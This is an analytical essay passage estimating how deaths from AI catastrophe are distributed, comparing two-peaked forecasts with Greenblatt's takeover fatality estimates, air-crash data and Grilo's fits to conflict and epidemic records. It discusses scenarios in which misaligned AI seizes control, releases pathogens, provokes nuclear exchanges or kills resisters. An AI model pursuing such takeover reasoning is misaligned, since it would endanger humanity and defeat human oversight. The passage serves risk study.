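AI-run industry might overheat or pollute the planet and accidentally kill billions of people, but not all. Proponents of the two-peaked view consider this unlikely because people who saw it coming would fight back. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. To kill billions and spare the rest, the AI would need a very particular level of concern for humans, high enough to rule out extermination but too low to prevent billions of incidental deaths.

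This argument leaves out human victories in which many people die. Humanity might lose a billion people before it shut the AI down, which would be a partial catastrophe. The argument also leaves out surrender. An AI that had beaten the world's armies could disarm the survivors instead of killing them, and many human wars have ended that way. Extermination would require the AI to fear the survivors enough to kill them all and to be strong enough to succeed. If the conflict were as one-sided as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the survivors would pose little direct danger, and the AI's reason to exterminate them would depend heavily on the chance that they build a second superintelligence.

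Another argument is that defences tend to hold until they fail badly. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories keep the death rate down, but it can rise more than tenfold once patients overwhelm them. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but if the army is defeated, massacres may soon follow. Proponents expect that military forces, hospitals, electricity grids and supply chains would likewise either hold against a hostile superintelligence or collapse. After a collapse, little would stop an engineered pandemic or robots that build more robots.

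Deaths can rise suddenly without everyone dying. If a pandemic's death toll rose from 0.5% of humanity to 5% because hospitals collapsed, 95% of people would still be alive.

For outcomes to be near-zero or near-total, defences in different places would also have to fail together. Suppose that humanity lives in 100 regions of equal population, and each has a 50% chance of losing everyone and otherwise loses no one. If all the regions share the same fate, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If their fates are independent, there is a 96% chance that between 40% and 60% of humanity dies. So even if defences within a region collapse suddenly, the worldwide toll can be close to half.

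A single enemy attacking everywhere at once, or the loss of a supply chain that every country needs, would link the regions' fates. Remote islands, private stockpiles and differences between national defences would weaken that link, as in Hanson's soft cutoff. Pandemics and genocides are awkward examples for proponents because they have struck some countries much harder than others.

### How narrow is the middle?

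Proponents also argue that few circumstances would lead AI to kill about half of humanity, and they compare this with air crashes. Most airline accidents kill nobody. The proponent of the two-peaked forecast says that roughly half of fatal accidents kill everyone on board and only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50%. He says this is because few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that kill about half of the passengers.

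US accident data broadly support him. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) counted 568 airline accidents from 1983 to 2000, 71 of them fatal, in *Survivability of Accidents Involving Part 121 U.S. Air Carrier Operations* (2001). Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) gives later figures for 35 serious accidents, each involving a fire, at least one death or serious injury, and at least substantial damage to the aircraft.

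| Share of people on board who survived | All accidents, 1983–2000 | Serious fire accidents, 1983–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 34 | 14 |
| 21–40% | 1 | 1 |
| 41–60% | 2 | 1 |
| 61–80% | 3 | 3 |
| 81–100% | 528 | 16 |

Among the 71 fatal accidents, 34 killed at least 80% of the people on board, and only six fell in the three middle rows. The claim that half of fatal crashes kill everyone is a slight overestimate, since some of the 34 had survivors. A larger share of the serious fire accidents fell in the middle rows. Of the 25 that killed anyone, five were in those rows and nine killed everyone.

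Counting deaths instead of crashes gives a closer comparison with expected deaths from AI. The NTSB lists 26 serious fire accidents up to 2000, which killed 1,215 people in total. The nine in which no more than a fifth of people survived account for 79% of those deaths, and the five in the middle rows account for 19%.

A separate set of crashes gives a similar result. *Survivability of occupants in commercial passenger aircraft accidents* (Ekman and Debacker, 2018) reports an average survival rate of 86.3%, or 95.6% excluding accidents that killed everyone. These figures imply that accidents with no survivors account for about 71% of the average death rate.

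Plane crashes offer a comparison because everyone on board goes through the same event. Koenig (1997), in *Exit-locating Devices, Aircraft Structural Strengthening and Improved Crew Drills*, describes a British study of 344 fatal accidents between 1973 and 1993. The study found three peaks in the share of people killed, including one in the middle. It left out many total losses because it covered only accidents that someone survived or might have survived. The researchers linked the middle peak to fires and landings on water, where survival depends on having time to escape. In accidents without fire or a water landing, no death rate fell between 34% and 87%.

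Intermediate death tolls are therefore rare when one shock hits everyone at once, and more common when people have time to escape. Humanity is spread across continents, and many AI disasters would unfold over weeks or years, which makes them more like a cabin fire than an impact. An AI disaster would be more like an impact if the AI could strike everywhere within hours, or if it pursued the people who escaped.

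#### The speed of growing power

For most of history nobody could destroy a city centre quickly, but within a few decades of the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, states had enough nuclear weapons to do it tens of thousands of times. A rapidly improving superintelligence might likewise move quickly from being able to kill only half of humanity to being able to kill everyone many times over. The extra capacity would add no deaths, so probability would concentrate at the death of everyone, as it can at the cap of a power law.

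Nuclear history supports only the part of this argument that concerns capability. States built enough weapons to destroy cities many times over, but none has used one in war since 1945. The number of deaths depended on what those states wanted to do. A superintelligence with the power to kill everyone might also have aims that led it to kill only some people, such as those who resisted or lived where it wanted to build.

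How narrow the middle looks also depends on how one measures the range of possible AI systems. Nobody knows how likely different combinations of capability and intention are, so a small part of that range could hold much of the probability.

A related argument, based on imagining a takeover step by step, is that a death rate below 5% or above 95% is more plausible than one near 35%, even if the takeover is violent. Even if this is true, rates between 5% and 95% could still account for a large share of expected deaths, because rates near 35% are only a small part of that range. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a death rate below 5%, a 30% chance of one above 95%, and a 40% chance spread evenly over the rates in between. The chance of a rate between 30% and 40% is then only about 4.4%, far less than the chance of either extreme, but the whole middle range accounts for about 40% of expected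 deaths.

### An AI that does not weigh costs

Arguments for human survival often assume that a misaligned superintelligence would calculate carefully how to pursue its goals, and so might spare people because keeping them alive would take few resources. The proponent of the two-peaked forecast doubts this. He thinks that when current AI systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a delusional or openly malicious persona. A future system in a similar state might try to kill everyone even if doing so endangered its own plans.

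He offers no count of incidents to support this reading, and a superintelligence might behave very differently from current systems. If he is right, deliberate extermination becomes more plausible, because an erratic AI might kill humans even if sparing them would take few resources. But such an AI would also be more likely to fail at exterminating humanity, which makes partial catastrophes more plausible too. It might attack before it was ready and lose after killing hundreds of millions, or abandon the attempt partway through.

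### Other routes to a total outcome

Nearly everyone could die without misaligned AI systems first seizing power. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts events that kill all or almost all humans into five categories, according to who intended the killing: a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, the AI itself, or no one. The categories cover every case by definition, and the paper gives a fictional example of each.

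The examples show that someone who considers AI takeover impossible could still believe in a total outcome, but not that one is likely. Critch and Tsimerman assign no probabilities to them. A classification of total outcomes also can't show that smaller disasters are rare, and some of the examples have obvious smaller versions. A war between states with automated weapons could end after 500 million deaths, and people losing farmland to machines could win protection before most of them starved.

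The example in which AI itself intends to kill fits the two-peaked view better. In it, a war kills a large part of humanity, and the survivors live comfortably under AI rule. The AI systems kill the survivors later, once they can run the economy without people. If this sequence is typical, a death toll of around half is followed by extinction.

Perrier's threshold model is a more formal attempt to explain why losses might jump. In the paper's notation, α is the property that crosses the threshold and *x* is the state of the AI system, and beyond the threshold the loss increases with *x*. Crossing leaves a gap between small and catastrophic losses only if it moves *x* far from the safe state at once. Perrier assumes that it does, but the paper's own worked example behaves differently. It uses the function

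*V*(*x*) = *x*³ − α*x*

A stable state lies at a minimum of *V*, where the slope 3*x*² − α is zero and *x* is positive. This gives

*x* = √(α/3)

The threshold is at α = 0, where *x* is also zero, so a system that barely crosses it causes only a small loss. If the loss is *x*², for instance, it equals α/3, so it grows in proportion to the distance past the threshold, and very large losses require α to go far past it. Because losses don't jump at the threshold, the example doesn't produce two peaks without further assumptions about how α varies.

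### Analogy in place of data

The obvious objection is that all of this argues by analogy. Nobody has observed a conflict with a superintelligence, and such a conflict could differ from air crashes, pandemics, genocides and nuclear weapons in ways that could change the answer. The death tolls of wars and epidemics fill much of the range between small and very large, so someone who started from those might expect no gap at all. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, makes a related complaint in its title. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists it among the critiques of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

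Proponents can reply that their critics also rely on analogy. Predicting AI deaths from past wars and epidemics assumes that deaths caused by a superintelligence would follow the same pattern, although no past enemy was more capable than all of humanity. Small AI failures may not be a better guide, as the ERRORQUAKE tests suggested for errors in text.

People who hold this view can also point out that total outcomes can dominate expected deaths even if middle outcomes are not rare. If the two are equally likely, middle outcomes kill half of humanity on average, and smaller disasters add little, then total outcomes still account for two-thirds of expected deaths.

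That last condition depends on the height of the upper peak, which none of the analogies helps to estimate. Air crashes may suggest that total losses outnumber partial ones, but they don't help us tell whether the chance of a total outcome from AI is 29% or 0.029%. If both the 29% and the 8% were a thousand times smaller, the distribution would still have two peaks, but the bands with those probabilities would together contribute about 2.6 million expected deaths, less than half of the 6 million from smaller disasters in the worked example.

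## The view that partial catastrophes carry much of the total

AI systems could seize control of the world and still leave a large part of humanity alive. If takeovers often end that way, partial catastrophes account for a larger share of expected deaths than the two-peaked forecast implies. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems take over, there is about a 25% chance that every human dies. He estimates that in the other 75% of takeovers, about 35% of people die on average.

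With 8 billion people alive, extinction contributes 25% × 8 billion, or 2 billion, expected deaths given a takeover. The other takeovers contribute 75% × 35% × 8 billion, or 2.1 billion. Extinction therefore accounts for 49% of the total of 4.1 billion, which is about half of humanity. In the two-peaked forecast that Levin wrote in reply to Greenblatt (*John Clark Levin's Shortform*), total outcomes account for 88% of expected deaths.

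Write *e* for the chance of extinction given a takeover and *m* for the average share of people who die in the other takeovers. Extinction's share of the expected deaths is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *m*)

which reaches one half when *e* = *m* / (1 + *m*). If *m* is 35%, that happens at 26%, so Greenblatt's 25% is almost exactly at the break-even point. If *m* were 20%, extinction would supply most of the deaths at any probability above 17%. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so the estimate is far too rough to show which side of the line is right.

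### What Greenblatt counts as death

Greenblatt counts some changes to living people as deaths. A change counts if an AI makes it without the person's informed consent and it either turns them into an extremely different person or is as bad as death in their own eyes. One of his examples is an AI that rewires people's brains so that they approve of it. Uploading, which means scanning a brain and running a copy of it on a computer, counts as death if the person would object even after reflection, but not if they agree to it. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt adds that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would not change his numbers much.

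Greenblatt defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. An AI that let everyone live to old age but prevented all births would seem to qualify, though it would cause no early deaths. He doesn't estimate how likely such slow extinctions are. If they made up a fifth of his 25%, early deaths from extinction would fall from 2 billion to 1.6 billion, and extinction's share of the total would fall from 49% to 43%.

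### The cost of sparing people

Greenblatt expects most AI systems that win full control to expand industry very fast. He thinks this would kill everyone by default, because the AI might boil the oceans with waste heat or consume the biosphere for energy and materials. People would survive only if the AI had some motive to keep them alive. The more it would have to give up to spare them, the stronger that motive would need to be.

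Sheltering people would mainly delay the AI. It could build at full speed until it had enough capacity to shelter everyone, pause while it moved people into the shelters, and then carry on. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Delay matters to an AI that wants to spread through space because the universe is expanding, so distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. But the AI would gather resources for billions of years, so a month's delay at the start would lose it only a tiny share, which Greenblatt puts at well under a billionth of everything it would eventually control. To leave the Earth intact, the AI would have to give up more than it would by building shelters, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might mean giving up about a trillionth.

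In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano gives a similar range of a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he points out that people would spend far more than that on helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in. Soares answers that people who protect nature might also remake it to suit themselves, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI that cared about humans in the same way might replace them with an improved imitation.

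Greenblatt thinks an AI might spare people either because its training made it care slightly about them or because other beings might reward it for doing so. Aliens it met later could reward it directly. It might also engage in "acausal trade", in which two agents that can never communicate each do what the other would want because each can predict how the other reasons. Asked how much each reason matters, he suggested, without much confidence, about 60% for trade, which depends on beings nobody has observed, and 40% for the AI's own preferences.

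#### When a small motive fails

A small motive to spare people would fail if the AI were impatient. If it valued the near future so highly that a month's delay would lose it much more than a millionth of what it wanted, avoiding the delay could outweigh its concern for people. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, since an impatient AI has less to gain from rewards far in the future and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

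Competition could also defeat it. Several AI systems might race to expand and fail to agree on a pause, and any one that stopped to build shelters could lose a large part of its resources to the others. Or the AI might never get round to it. Human organisations rarely do a good job on very minor goals that take very few resources and are unrelated to their main work, and an AI might be no better.

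Greenblatt puts the chance that a small motive exists at 85% and the chance that it fails for one of these reasons at 20%. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore 85% × 80%, or roughly 70%. He raises this to about 75% because the AI might care about people a great deal or might not want rapid expansion. That leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

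### Does slight concern buy anything?

A commenter on Greenblatt's post objects that caring slightly about something is not the same as setting aside part of one's budget for it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. On this argument, an AI that must give up even one galaxy to spare humanity will do so only if it prefers living humans to whatever it could do with that galaxy's hundred billion stars, even if it owns billions of other galaxies.

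Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of concern, which makes an agent willing to give up a tiny fraction of its wealth however large that wealth is. People often behave this way. Few would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain another galaxy, even if they could do a lot of good with it. The commenter thinks this reflects a human insensitivity to scale that a superintelligence is unlikely to share, because such insensitivity would interfere with many of its other abilities.

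An AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged, and always wants more of it arranged its way, has no reason to spare anyone. Greenblatt accepts this. But an AI that respects the wishes of existing beings might spare everyone, even if doing so took almost all of its resources. The estimate therefore depends on which kind of preferences an AI has. The fact that keeping people alive would take few resources makes survival more likely only if the AI has the second kind.

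Another commenter, under Redwood's version of the post, agrees with much of the reasoning but gives at most a 10–15% chance that the AI cares "even a little bit". The commenter assigns only about 1% to preferences that survive from training, arguing that an AI aligned well enough to value living humans probably wouldn't have taken over. They assign another 1% to trade with humans in other branches of a quantum multiverse, and only 5–10% to trade with aliens, because the aliens would have to care about humans in particular and not just about happy beings in general.

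This disagreement alone can change whether extinction dominates expected deaths. Greenblatt gives a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion, equal to his chance that the AI has no motive to spare anyone. If both were 85% instead, the total chance of extinction given a takeover would be about 86%, including the smaller chances he gives to other causes. Extinction would then account for about 95% of expected deaths, even if takeovers without extinction still killed 35% of people on average.

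### Deaths during the takeover

A weak desire to spare people would do little to protect them while the AI was still fighting for control, because killing them might decide whether it wins. The AI would have to care about people a great deal to accept a lower chance of winning. Greenblatt guesses that the takeover itself kills about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone, assuming industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction anyway.

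That average covers outcomes that he thinks could range from almost no deaths to the deaths of most of humanity. A weak AI might need to kill more people than a strong one to be sure of winning. If many AI systems go rogue, it is more likely that at least one would gain from releasing a pandemic. He also includes failed attempts that come before the successful one. But an AI might do better by killing few people, because it could keep human allies during the transition.

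Greenblatt compares an AI takeover to human coups, which typically kill a small fraction of the country's people and are often easiest to carry out without bloodshed. Other commenters doubt that this applies to AI, because coup leaders want a population to rule and a country that others will trade with, whereas an AI with enough robots needs neither. One argues that an AI only a little more capable than humanity would face threats from missile strikes, sabotage and rival AI systems, and that an engineered virus would remove them all at once.

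Greenblatt answers with two reasons to favour a partial death toll. Early in a takeover, mass killing would alarm governments and provoke a stronger response, while an AI that waited could gain control gradually until it no longer needed to kill anyone. Killing more people may also stop being useful at some point. If killing 30% of humanity wrecked every army and government that could resist, killing 90% might add little to the AI's chance of winning.

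Nuclear war illustrates the second consideration. A commenter suggests that an AI could trick states into a nuclear exchange and rebuild from whatever robots and factories survived. Greenblatt thinks a large exchange would probably kill well under half of humanity, perhaps less than 25%, with fewer than a billion deaths from the explosions. The commenter had assumed a much deadlier nuclear winter but, after checking, accepted that this assumption was probably out of date. An AI could take power this way and leave most people alive, but their later survival would depend on the motives discussed above.

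The third cause in Greenblatt's estimate is an AI that wants to kill people or do something equivalent to them. Humans feature prominently in AI training data, so a misaligned system might end up with strange preferences about them. Another party might also pay an AI to carry out a threat against humanity. Greenblatt considers this unlikely and puts the chance of many deaths from this cause at 8%, including a 4% chance of extinction.

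### Rebuilding the total from its causes

Greenblatt gives figures for each cause but doesn't show how they combine into his 25% and 35%, so the table reconstructs the calculation. The right-hand column averages each cause's non-extinction deaths over all the takeovers in which that cause doesn't lead to extinction.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Average share killed otherwise |
|---|---|---|
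| Industrial expansion | 15% | 16% |
| Active wish to kill | 4% | 3% |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 21% |
| All causes together | 22% | 36% |

The 16% comes from Greenblatt's statement that expansion adds about 14 percentage points of deaths in cases short of extinction, half from cases in which most people die and half from cases in which fewer do. Dividing 14% by the 85% of takeovers in which expansion doesn't kill everyone gives 16%. The 3% assumes that an AI that actively wants to kill people kills 70% of humanity when it doesn't kill everyone. The bottom row treats the causes as independent, so the chance of avoiding extinction is 85% × 96% × 95%, or 78%. The share of people who survive in those cases is about 84% × 97% × 79%, or 64%.

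The result is close to Greenblatt's own, and expected deaths are again about half of humanity. In this estimate, industrial expansion causes most of the extinction, while the violence of the takeover is the largest cause of death when humanity survives. Evidence that AI systems care slightly about people would therefore mainly lower expected deaths from extinction, while evidence that they could take over peacefully would mainly lower expected deaths from partial catastrophes and raise extinction's share of the total.

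In a later comment, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from 25% to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. If the second figure also refers to expansion alone, and the other inputs stay the same, the chance of extinction from all causes rises to about 32%. Expected deaths rise to 57% of humanity, and extinction accounts for 55% of them.

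### What an average of 35% can hide

The 35% is an average over all takeovers that fall short of extinction. Very different distributions can have the same average, so the 35% alone doesn't show how many of those takeovers are partial catastrophes. Some may kill almost nobody, and others may leave only a few thousand survivors, which makes them total outcomes even without extinction. The table keeps Greenblatt's 25% and 35% fixed and changes only the distribution behind the average, treating "nearly everyone" as 100%.

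| Takeovers without extinction | Total outcomes' share of deaths | Partial catastrophes' share |
|---|---|---|
| All kill 35% of people | 49% | 51% |
| 20% kill nearly everyone, 30% kill half, 50% kill no one | 78% | 22% |
| 35% kill nearly everyone, 65% kill no one | 100% | 0% |

The bottom row has two peaks, as in Levin's forecast, but it matches Greenblatt's figures for the chance of extinction and the average toll. Levin and Greenblatt could therefore agree on both figures and still disagree about whether partial catastrophes matter.

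In comments under Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that everyone would die in that case. He later edited this to about a 40% chance that it would kill more than half of humanity and a 20% chance that it would kill more than 99%. The edited figures leave 20% for death tolls between half and 99%, and 60% for lower ones. If takeovers in those two ranges kill 75% and 10% of people on average, takeovers that kill more than 99% account for 49% of expected deaths, the middle range for 37%, and the lowest for 15%.

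So he does seem to put substantial probability on partial catastrophes. But his range for these, from half to 99% of people dying, is wide. Many forecasters would call anything above 95% a total catastrophe, and if most of the probability in his range lay there, his distribution would look much more like Levin's. His estimates are also unstable, since his probability that more than 99% die fell from 50% to 20% without any new data.

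### Catastrophes around a billion deaths

Greenblatt's estimate covers only futures in which a takeover succeeds. Expected deaths also include those from AI disasters in which humans keep or regain control, and these disasters are unlikely to kill everyone. For example, as a commenter on Soares's post points out, the first AI to attempt extermination may lack the power to succeed.

In another online discussion, one participant asked for a plausible story in which AI kills about a billion people instead of a few million or almost 8 billion, and said that a billion seemed a narrow target. The participant then suggested that someone might use AI to commit genocide, or that rapid growth in an AI-run economy might wreck the environment before people brought it under control. A respondent added that states might fight a world war or a nuclear war. The respondent also suggested that an AI might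 release a pathogen to destabilise the world and strengthen its own position, or slaughter people in the countries it controlled because they threatened its rule.

The reply gives a low-confidence guess that deaths in such catastrophes follow a lognormal distribution centred on about 1 billion. For scale, a war that killed the same fraction of humanity as the Second World War would now kill about 300 million people. The reply doesn't give a spread, but if the log standard deviation is 1, about two-thirds of these catastrophes kill between 370 million and 2.7 billion people. If any toll above 8 billion is counted as 8 billion, partial catastrophes and total outcomes supply 88% of the expected deaths from this distribution, and the death of everyone supplies 10%.

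Exactly 1 billion deaths is improbable, but several unrelated causes could each kill between about 300 million and 3 billion people. None of them requires an AI to care about human life just enough to spare some people, because the killing stops when one side wins a war or when governments contain an outbreak. However, the list only describes scenarios and gives no probability for any of them, and the centre of the distribution is a guess about events that have no precedent at that scale.

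Adding such disasters lowers extinction's share of expected deaths by an amount that depends on how likely they are. Suppose there is a 10% chance of takeover, with Greenblatt's figures for its consequences, and a separate 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people without a takeover. Extinction contributes 200 million expected deaths, other takeovers 210 million and the separate catastrophe 100 million. Including the separate catastrophe lowers extinction's share from 49% to 39%. If that catastrophe had only a 1% chance, extinction's share would be 48%.

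### Small disasters that lead to larger ones

One disaster can cause another, but the estimates so far treat disasters of different sizes as alternatives. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. In the "decisive" route, an advanced AI causes the catastrophe in one abrupt, large-scale event. In the "accumulative" route, many less severe disruptions weaken society over a long period, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

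Her example is set in 2035, in a world that depends on AI and connected devices. AI-generated fakes and mass surveillance have destroyed trust in the media and public institutions, criminals break into household devices, and automated trading has made markets fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people riot. Because nobody knows what to believe, governments can't restore order or work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system intends any of this, and none needs to be superintelligent.

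Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 shows how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. But COVID-19 disrupted life almost everywhere and killed well under 1% of humanity, so its spread doesn't show that the harm from a global crisis would be close to total. Her scenario also ends in a possible irreversible collapse, for which she gives no death toll. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less likely than the decisive one, but she assigns no probabilities and calls for simulations to test the idea.

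Even without probabilities, her account raises a problem for any attempt to divide expected deaths by size of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a cyberattack that kills 50 million people. If it happens, there is a 20% chance that it leads to wars that kill another 2 billion. If the wars happen, there is a 25% chance that society collapses and the remaining 5.95 billion people die. These invented numbers give 74.75 million expected deaths, but there are at least three ways to assign those deaths to catastrophes of different sizes.

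| How deaths are assigned | Mid-scale disaster | Partial catastrophe | Total outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the final toll of the whole chain | 5% | 41% | 54% |
| To the stage in which people die | 7% | 54% | 40% |
| To the event that started the chain | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the top row, if everyone dies, all 8 billion deaths count towards the total outcome, including those from the cyberattack and the wars. In the middle row, the 2 billion war deaths count towards the partial catastrophe even if a collapse follows. In the bottom row, every death counts towards the cyberattack, since none of the later events would have happened without it. The probabilities and the number of deaths are the same throughout, but different disasters account for most expected deaths in each row.

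The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, thinks of an existential catastrophe as one decisive moment rather than a series of harms that add up. That fits a severity distribution in which each outcome has one final toll, as in the top row. Greenblatt's estimate also uses final tolls. If a takeover kills a fifth of humanity and industrial expansion kills the rest a century later, he counts the whole sequence as extinction. A severity distribution needs some rule like this, but the rule gives extinction a larger share of expected deaths than counting each stage's deaths separately would.

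Mixing the rules counts some people twice. In the example, an analyst might add 45 million expected deaths from a study of cyberattacks and wars to 40 million from a separate forecast of a 0.5% chance of extinction. The total of 85 million is about 10 million too high, because both figures include the people who die in the attack and the wars before a final collapse.

A smaller disaster can also make extinction less likely. For example, a failed AI attack that killed 500 million people might lead governments to shut down the most dangerous systems. If the attack had a 5% chance and the shutdown lowered the later chance of extinction from 2% to 1%, the attack would add 25 million expected deaths, while the shutdown would remove about 4 million.

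## The view that history leaves little room for an extinction tail

Wars and epidemics have killed hundreds of millions of people, but none has come close to killing everyone. Some people conclude that we should start by assigning a very low probability of extinction to any new kind of disaster, including one caused by AI. If they are right, extinction contributes almost nothing to expected deaths. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo (2024) makes this case using six centuries of data on armed conflict.

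### Conflict deaths since 1400

Grilo uses the Conflict Catalog, Peter Brecke's dataset of conflicts that killed at least 32 people in a year. It includes deaths of civilians and soldiers, whether from fighting, disease or starvation. For each year from 1400 to 2000, Grilo estimates the share of the world's population that died in conflicts. The average is 0.0906% a year, which would be about 7 million people today.

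| Share of humanity killed in the year | Equivalent today | Number of years | Share of the summed annual death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.001% | Under 80,000 | 24 | 0.02% |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 80,000 to 800,000 | 117 | 1.2% |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 800,000 to 8 million | 328 | 23.0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 8 million to 80 million | 132 | 75.8% |

The bottom row contains 22% of the years and three-quarters of the total. But deaths in the worst year came to only 0.992% of humanity, so every year in the table falls within the range of a mid-scale disaster.

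Deaths can be concentrated in the worst years on record without extinction contributing much. Extinction would be 100 times larger than the worst year on record, but its contribution to expected deaths depends on its probability, which the table doesn't contain. To add as many expected deaths as all recorded conflicts, extinction would need an annual probability of 0.0906%, or about 1 in 1,100.

### Extending the curve to extinction

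To estimate that probability, Grilo fits power laws to the data and calculates the chance that a year's deaths exceed the whole population. He repeats the fit many times, leaving out more of the milder years each time.

| Years included in the fit | Annual chance that conflict kills everyone |
|---|---|
| The worst 48% | About 1 in 8,000 |
| Those above roughly 0.1% of humanity | About 1 in 100,000 |
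| The worst 32 | About 9 in a trillion |

The estimate falls about a millionfold between the second row and the third. Grilo puts most weight on the third because he thinks that the worst years are the best guide to even worse ones and that 32 points are enough for a reliable fit. With a chance of 9 in a trillion, extinction adds less than 0.1 expected deaths a year, compared with about 7 million from recorded conflicts.

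The estimate is low because the highest death rates are close together. About 30 of the years had death rates above 0.597%, but the highest was only 0.992%, or 1.7 times that level. If the tail index were 1, the death rate in the worst of 30 such years would typically be tens of times the rate in the mildest. The fit to the worst 32 years implies an index above 4.

A single war may explain much of this bunching. The deadliest years fall in the first half of the 17th century, and Grilo attributes them to the Thirty Years' War. That war spanned 31 calendar years, from 1618 to 1648, and the fit includes 32. A long war that kills at a similar rate each year produces similar data points, and a line through them is steep no matter how much deadlier another war could be. If most of the 32 points come from this war, the fit mainly describes how its death rate varied from year to year.

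The ranking of years also depends on a correction for missing records. Brecke guessed that the catalogue includes 3% to 5% of conflict deaths in 1400 and about 10% around 1700, which he called "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Grilo's correction therefore multiplies recorded deaths during the Thirty Years' War by 11 or 12. Without the correction, the worst years are those of the two world wars.

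A commenter on an earlier post by Grilo, *Can a war cause human extinction?*, suggested treating each war, rather than each year, as one observation. Years within a war are not independent, and the commenter suspected that using them biases the estimate downwards. Grilo prefers annual data because a long disaster can kill as many people as were alive at its start without ending humanity. For example, an epidemic that killed 1% of people every year for a century might leave the population unchanged if enough children were born. That is a good reason not to equate a total toll of 8 billion with extinction, but the years of a 31-year war are still not 31 independent observations.

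Grilo also argues that the curve should steepen because deaths can't exceed the world's population. But the curve steepens when deaths reach about 0.1% of humanity, far below that limit. Something else must limit deaths at that level, such as how many people armies can reach or how long states can pay for a war. New weapons could raise such limits.

### Other curves through the same data

Grilo also fitted all 111 types of distribution in a standard statistics library to the worst 10% of years. The median annual probability of extinction across these fits was zero, but the 95th percentile was 5.02%. He rejects the higher figure because, at that rate, humanity would have had only about a 4 in 100 trillion chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000.

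Survival rules out the highest estimates but not those in the middle. One of the curves, the generalised Pareto, gave an annual extinction probability of 0.035%. Statisticians often use this curve for extremes because theory predicts that many tails approach it. At that level of risk, humanity would have about an 81% chance of surviving 601 years, so the historical record is no evidence against it. Extinction would then add more than a third as many expected deaths as all the recorded conflicts. Grilo thinks this curve fits poorly on the graph, but its numerical score was slightly better than that of the ordinary power law, which put the chance of extinction at zero.

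The results were reversed in his earlier analysis of wars from 1816 to 2014, where the generalised Pareto gave exactly zero and the power law gave 0.0122% a year. Neither curve consistently gives the more cautious estimate, and changing the dataset was enough to move each between zero and a probability large enough to matter.

### Epidemics have a heavier tail

Grilo reached a different conclusion about disease in *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* (2024), which applies the same method to data from 1500 to 2023. Years in which epidemics killed at least 1% of humanity account for about half of the sum of annual death rates. The two worst years, 1519 and 1520, each had a death rate above 10% and together account for 16.5% of the sum.

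His estimate of the annual chance of extinction rises and falls as he drops milder years from the fit. It is 0.02% when the fit starts at a death rate of 0.2%, and 0.08% when it starts at 1.3%. It falls to 0.0001% at 7.30%, rises to 0.001% at 7.39%, and becomes negligible when only the two worst years remain. He concludes that, as far as past data can show, a pandemic could possibly cause extinction.

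The estimates for the worst years are again doubtful. Grilo applied the correction he had used for conflicts, which multiplies recorded deaths in 1520 by about 16. His death rate for that year, 10.3%, implies around 47 million deaths in a world of about 460 million people. Cirillo and Taleb list between 5 and 8 million deaths for that year's smallpox epidemic in Mexico. Other outbreaks add to the total, but the correction probably overstates it.

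A commenter on Grilo's pandemic analysis noted that many of these deaths occurred when European diseases reached people in the Americas who had never been exposed to them. No large population is that isolated today. The commenter also pointed out that the historical record doesn't cover engineered pathogens, which they consider the larger worry. Grilo agreed with the first point, and guessed that the annual chance of extinction from a natural pandemic is below 1 in 10 billion, far lower than the estimates from most of his fits.

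#### Cirillo and Taleb's estimate

Cirillo and Taleb's dataset covers 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020, including two that predate Grilo's series and killed a much larger share of humanity. On their central estimates, the Plague of Justinian killed 62.5 million of the world's 213 million people, or 29%, and the Black Death killed 137.5 million of 392 million, or 35%. Both would count as partial catastrophes. The Black Death accounts for about 39% of deaths in the dataset, so the average depends heavily on one event.

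To stretch the scale near the cap, as described earlier, they replace each death toll *Y* with

*L* − *H* × ln((*H* − *Y*) / (*H* − *L*))

where *L* is the smallest toll in the count and *H* is the world's population, 7.7 billion in their calculation. This hardly changes the tolls in the record. The Black Death's 137.5 million becomes about 139 million. But a toll of half the population becomes 5.3 billion, and a toll of 95% becomes 23 billion.

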